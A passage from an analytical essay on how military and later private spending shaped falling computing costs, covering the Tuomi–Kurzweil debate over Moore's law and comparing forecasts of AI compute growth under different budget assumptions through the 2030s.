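But costs were also falling for other reasons. If they fell by 15 to 26 percent a year without any help from experience, as in the calculation for 1968 to 2002, the price would have halved in roughly two and a half to four and a half years. It could have taken longer, since progress would probably have been slower without chip sales to pay for research. But companies were already selling ordinary transistors to civilian customers, and many improvements in making transistors also helped in making integrated circuits. For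 computers, A. C. Nielsen's early interest and the machine J. Lyons built for its bakeries suggest that businesses would eventually have created a market too.

Military projects may have had a more lasting effect through the people they trained. Ruttan cites an estimate that SAGE at one point employed about 700 of the 1,200 programmers in the United States. This left fewer programmers for civilian companies while SAGE lasted, but many of those it employed would not have learned to program without it, and most later moved to other employers. People who had worked for military sponsors also founded Control Data and Digital Equipment Corporation, which later sold to many civilian customers.

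Funding universities could make the effect last even longer, because graduates can teach the next generation. According to Mowery, the number of American and Canadian universities awarding doctorates in computer science rose from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. Defence agencies paid for much of the research in these departments. Without that money, some of the students would still have become engineers or mathematicians, and growing companies would have trained more of their own staff.

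But a larger workforce would not necessarily make growth permanently faster. If military training left the industry with 10 percent more researchers at every later date, and research kept getting harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the industry would eventually be about a year and a half ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

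## What does the history imply for forecasts that extend the trend?

If military money mainly made progress happen sooner, forecasters can extend the trend without assuming that the Pentagon will keep paying. They still have to decide whether the trend depends on continued funding from someone else. Ray Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi argued about this in 2002 and 2003, when the armed forces had been minor customers for more than two decades.

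### Tuomi and Kurzweil on special conditions

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that chips had improved under "very special economic conditions". Moore's original forecast assumed that customers would buy whatever factories could make, but the industry repeatedly ran out of uses for its chips before new ones appeared. Between 1965 and 1968, manufacturers could print more components on a chip than designers knew how to use. Moore later recalled that they never solved this problem. Calculators and memory chips, simple to design and sold in large numbers, let them avoid it. The industry, in Moore's words, "developed a different set of markets to keep itself busy". To these markets Tuomi adds minicomputers and mainframes, then the IBM PC, and in the 1990s the internet.

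The PC came at a bad moment for chipmakers. In 1983 customers asked Intel for three times as much as it thought it could make, and the whole industry expanded its factories. Demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted. Prices collapsed, and Intel closed about a dozen factories and cut a third of its staff.

Tuomi expected the rescues to stop. Computing was growing to more than a couple of percent of national economies, and he thought an industry that large would have to depend on what people actually needed.

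Kurzweil replied in 2003 that every technology develops under special conditions, and that new markets are not a matter of luck. Falling prices create them, because people can afford to use calculation for more things as it gets cheaper. The two men were due to debate in person that year, according to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003).

Some of Tuomi's history supports Kurzweil. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce of Fairchild promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected costs to fall quickly. Noyce and Moore took this approach to Intel, and it spread through the industry. Low prices were a deliberate way to find customers. Since 2002, smartphones, cloud computing and artificial intelligence have all become large markets for chips, and each new market makes luck a weaker explanation. However, if one of the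 rescues had failed, nobody would be extending this trend.

Tuomi's list leaves out the first rescue, which also fits Kurzweil's reply worst. In 1962 integrated circuits were far too expensive to attract civilian customers on price, and missile and space programmes bought nearly all of them. Falling prices can create new markets only after someone has paid the high early prices. Tuomi cites Moore's view that the military was not an important driver after 1962, but that is hard to reconcile with a government share of 94 percent in 1963.

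### The errors in Tuomi's figures

Kurzweil also found mistakes in Tuomi's arithmetic. Tuomi wanted to test the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months, so he converted yearly price falls into halving times. But he seems to have used the formula for growth. Something that grows by 41 percent a year doubles in 24 months. A price that falls by 41 percent a year drops to 59 percent of its previous level, and it halves in

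ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.31 years, or about 16 months.

The same mistake affects his other halving times, including the one he derived from the economist Ariel Pakes's estimate for the late 1990s.

| Personal computer prices | Yearly fall | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
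| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

Calculated with the correct formula, desktop prices in the late 1990s were halving in less than 18 months. But much of Tuomi's case against the 18-month rule still holds, because prices fell more slowly than that before 1994, and Pakes, who adjusted for quality differently, found a much slower fall over almost the same years of the late 1990s.

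Tuomi's claim that Moore's law was never valid is too strong. By the figures he quotes, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the count doubled every 2.04 years on average, almost exactly as Moore forecast in 1975. But growth was uneven. Tuomi found that the doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, then lengthened to 33 months after the 80386 and 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The count then jumped, largely because Intel began putting more memory on the same chip.

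Kurzweil and Tuomi also disagreed about why Moore changed his doubling time from one year to two. Kurzweil thought Moore was correcting an early mistake, while Tuomi thought progress was slowing. Moore's reasoning, as Tuomi reports it, supports Tuomi's view. Moore attributed a 640-fold gain since 1959 to larger chips and finer lines, and another hundredfold to clever circuit design, which he thought was nearly exhausted. A 640-fold gain in sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years, so a forecast of about two years makes sense if the gains from clever design were ending.

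Kling, an economist who discussed the paper, points out that the difference between these doubling times matters a great deal for predictions that reach as far ahead as Kurzweil's. He also draws a broader lesson from Tuomi, that economists shouldn't treat improvements in computers as if they came from outside the economy.

### What different readings of the history predict

If the trend continues regardless of who pays, a forecaster can extend the old growth rate through any change of customers, and a slump in spending should make little difference. The loss of the military market fits this view reasonably well, but the slowdown in ordinary processors after 2005 shows that the growth rate can fall by half even without a slump.

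Alternatively, the trend may continue only while some buyer's spending keeps growing, because each improvement takes more research than the last. Economists often write the logarithmic growth rate of a technology as

g = cS / A^β,

where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Bloom and colleagues found that progress per researcher fell by 6.8 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent, which implies that β is about 0.068 / 0.35, or 0.19. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate after t years would be

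g(t) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t).

Growth would fall from 35 percent to 31 percent after two years, 21 percent after ten and 15 percent after twenty. The drop in the first two years is small enough that a forecaster could easily miss it.

The trend may also have depended on conditions that won't recur, in which case it should slow even if spending keeps rising. Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument in *Slowing Moore's Law*. During more than sixty years of steady progress, nobody had seriously tried to stop Moore's law, and no major war had reached the countries that make chips. Governments had also subsidised research heavily, first to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and later because computing had become important to the American economy. The record therefore can't show that progress would continue without this support, and a government that wanted to slow hardware progress could begin by withdrawing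 it.

This is a good argument against treating the trend as a law of nature, but we can't infer from it how much the subsidies matter now. In 2023 the Pentagon's funding for microelectronics research with civilian uses was less than 2 percent of what American chip companies spent on research. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, losing 2 percent of research effort would eventually put the industry only about three and a half months behind. Cutting university research and factory subsidies as well would do more damage, as would ending research altogether. If research ended, Branwen expects manufacturers would find a few more savings in existing factories and then stall.

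The rising cost of chip factories may be a more serious problem. Branwen gives the cost of a leading factory as $1.5 billion in 1998, $5 billion in 2010, and an estimated $20 billion for one that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning in 2017. A model by Karl Rupp and Siegfried Selberherr, which Branwen quotes, assumes that transistor counts will grow more slowly once a factory costs a certain share of world output. If that share is 0.01 percent, the slowdown starts around 2015, and if it is 0.03 percent, around 2025. The higher share now comes to more than $30 billion, about what Branwen expects TSMC to pay for a factory in 2028. But the share is an assumption, and companies have since shown that they will spend far more than this on computing.

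A similar trend, the falling cost of hard disk storage, did slow. According to figures Branwen takes from the storage company Backblaze, the cost of a gigabyte fell by 45 percent in the two years to January 2011 but by only 26 percent in the two years to January 2017. Floods in Thailand had damaged factories in 2011, mergers had left only three manufacturers, and people were buying tablets instead of desktop computers. It isn't clear which of these mattered most.

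### How newer forecasts treat spending

Kurzweil's second set of equations made progress depend on spending, but he assumed that spending would grow exponentially. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast spending instead. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that she did this by combining forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms.

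In Cotra's central case, the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Spending on the most expensive training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the leading economy's output. Over ten years, cheaper hardware multiplies the computation in such a run by 16 and higher spending multiplies it by 32.

In this model, hardware prices fall at the same rate regardless of spending. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, hardware instead improves in response to research investment, according to the same kind of equation as the one for g above. Spending therefore buys more chips now and, through research, leads to better chips later. Military spending in the 1950s and 1960s also had both effects.

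The distinction matters because most of the recent growth in computation for the largest training runs came from bigger budgets. In the decade before Davidson's report, that computation grew about fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounted for about a sixth of the growth and bigger budgets for the rest.

More recent forecasts also consider how quickly spending can produce working computers. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, a customer who buys a few chips pays the normal price, but a sudden worldwide increase in demand raises the price because chip suppliers need time to expand. This short-run effect is the opposite of a learning curve, in which the price falls as total production grows.

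Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that larger expansions of computing take longer to complete. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors want to see a return on one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer projects slow growth. On past trends, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but with these delays it would take until about 2035.

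The slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's budget yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had simply extrapolated from the hardware cost of the leading system, which was growing 1.9-fold a year and at that rate would reach about $200 billion by 2030.

Electric power and chip supply could also limit growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the capacity of all AI data centres will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031, even after a slowdown. It calculates that the machines that print the most advanced chips could in theory support more than twice that capacity, but expects other components,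 such as fast memory, to be harder to get.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems grew 160-fold between 2022 and 2026. The number of chips in a system rose from about 24,000 to between 400,000 and 500,000, which accounts for nearly three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips account for the rest. A company can't keep multiplying the number of chips at this rate without enormous budgets, and the post predicts that growth will slow after 2028.

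Some researchers still take the trend as given. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes that installed computing capacity doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Over three years, the faster rate would produce about 3.6 times as much growth as the slower one.

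### What slower spending would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a change in spending would affect what AI systems can do. It measures their ability by time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the computing power OpenAI used for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

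In their model, the time horizon depends on computing power and on the quality of algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. Slower growth in computing therefore slows AI in both ways, and the model gives a simple rule:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of computing × (past growth of time horizon / past growth of computing).

Whitfill and colleagues then replaced the past trend with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They assumed the price of computing would keep falling at its old rate. On the old trend, AI agents could complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability by 2029, but with slower spending they could not do so until 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years.

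In a test on larger and smaller versions of the Llama and Qwen language models, the time horizon rose with computing power roughly as predicted, although it levelled off slightly for the largest versions. A bigger weakness is the assumption that computing power, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems could find much better algorithms without more computing power, a fall in spending would matter less.

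### Who pays in 2026

The analyst consensus is that the largest American technology companies will spend about $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for AI spending alone rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

The Pentagon requested roughly $180 billion for all research, development and testing in the 2026 financial year, mostly for weapons. That whole amount is less than a quarter of what these companies are spending. In 1950 the government spent three times as much as industry on computer research. The comparison is loose because most of the companies' money buys chips that already exist, but their orders also help pay for research on the next ones.

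Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70 percent a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their cash from operations grew by about 23 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. On these trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so by the second quarter. The companies are still very profitable, but FactSet (2026) finds that they increasingly rely on borrowing, new shares and leases to pay for their data centres.

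In November 2026 Fortune reported that the AI developer Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Anthropic would take about 22 years to spend $895 billion at the third-quarter rate, but only two and a half years if its spending kept growing fourfold a year. The commitments are hard to explain unless Anthropic expects a lot more growth.

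The armed forces funded ENIAC and SAGE without needing them to make a profit. Today's investors eventually need a return, so they could cut spending for ordinary business reasons, as chipmakers did in 1985. Military budgets could also fall suddenly, but usually because of politics or the end of a war.

### The same forecast with different budgets

A simple calculation shows how much the forecast depends on these budgets. Suppose the question is when the largest technology companies will be buying a hundred times as much computing power a year as they do now. The growth rate of their purchases is the growth of spending plus the growth of price-performance. Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips gives about 40 percent a year for price-performance on a logarithmic scale. Spending growth of 70 percent a year is a logarithmic rate of 53 percent, so

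time = ln 100 / (0.53 + 0.40) ≈ 5 years.

If spending stays flat, the calculation becomes

time = ln 100 / 0.40 ≈ 11.5 years.

The table adds a case in which spending grows only as fast as the companies' operating cash flow. In the last row, chip research also stops growing, and price-performance improves more slowly, following the formula based on Bloom and colleagues' figures.

| Assumption | Time to a hundredfold increase | Yearly spending by then |
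|---|---|---|
| Spending grows by 70% a year | 5 years | $11 trillion |
| Spending grows by 23% a year | 7.6 years | $3.8 trillion |
| Spending stays flat | 11.5 years | $0.8 trillion |
| Spending and chip research both stay flat | 18.6 years | $0.8 trillion |

The fastest case is barely possible, because $11 trillion is nearly a tenth of the world's current output. Spending growth will have to slow well before that point, even if AI is very profitable. The other times are probably too short, because the companies also pay for buildings and power, which don't get cheaper as quickly as computing. The last row is the least certain, since it applies a result about the density of ordinary chips to the price of AI chips.

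With flat budgets, the forecast is 11.5 years if the trend continues regardless of who pays, but closer to 18.6 years if it depends on growing research. That gap of about seven years is slightly larger than the gap between the forecasts for flat spending and for the current boom.

### State-funded computing

Governments could take over some of the spending if private investors lost interest. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund equals about 3 percent of what the largest American technology companies will spend in 2026, though it is also meant to attract private money.

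A government programme could affect timing more than its share of spending suggests. Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown depends on investors waiting for returns, and Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten those delays. The Air Force, for example, paid for SAGE without waiting for commercial returns.

But large government orders would now compete with commercial ones for the same chips. *GATE*'s assumptions imply that if suppliers could not expand quickly, prices would rise and other customers would get fewer chips. Even large orders would add little to manufacturing experience in a market of this size.

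Research on better chips would probably be a more effective use of the money, because the benefits would last longer. Twenty billion euros is more than a third of what American chip companies spend on research and development in a year.
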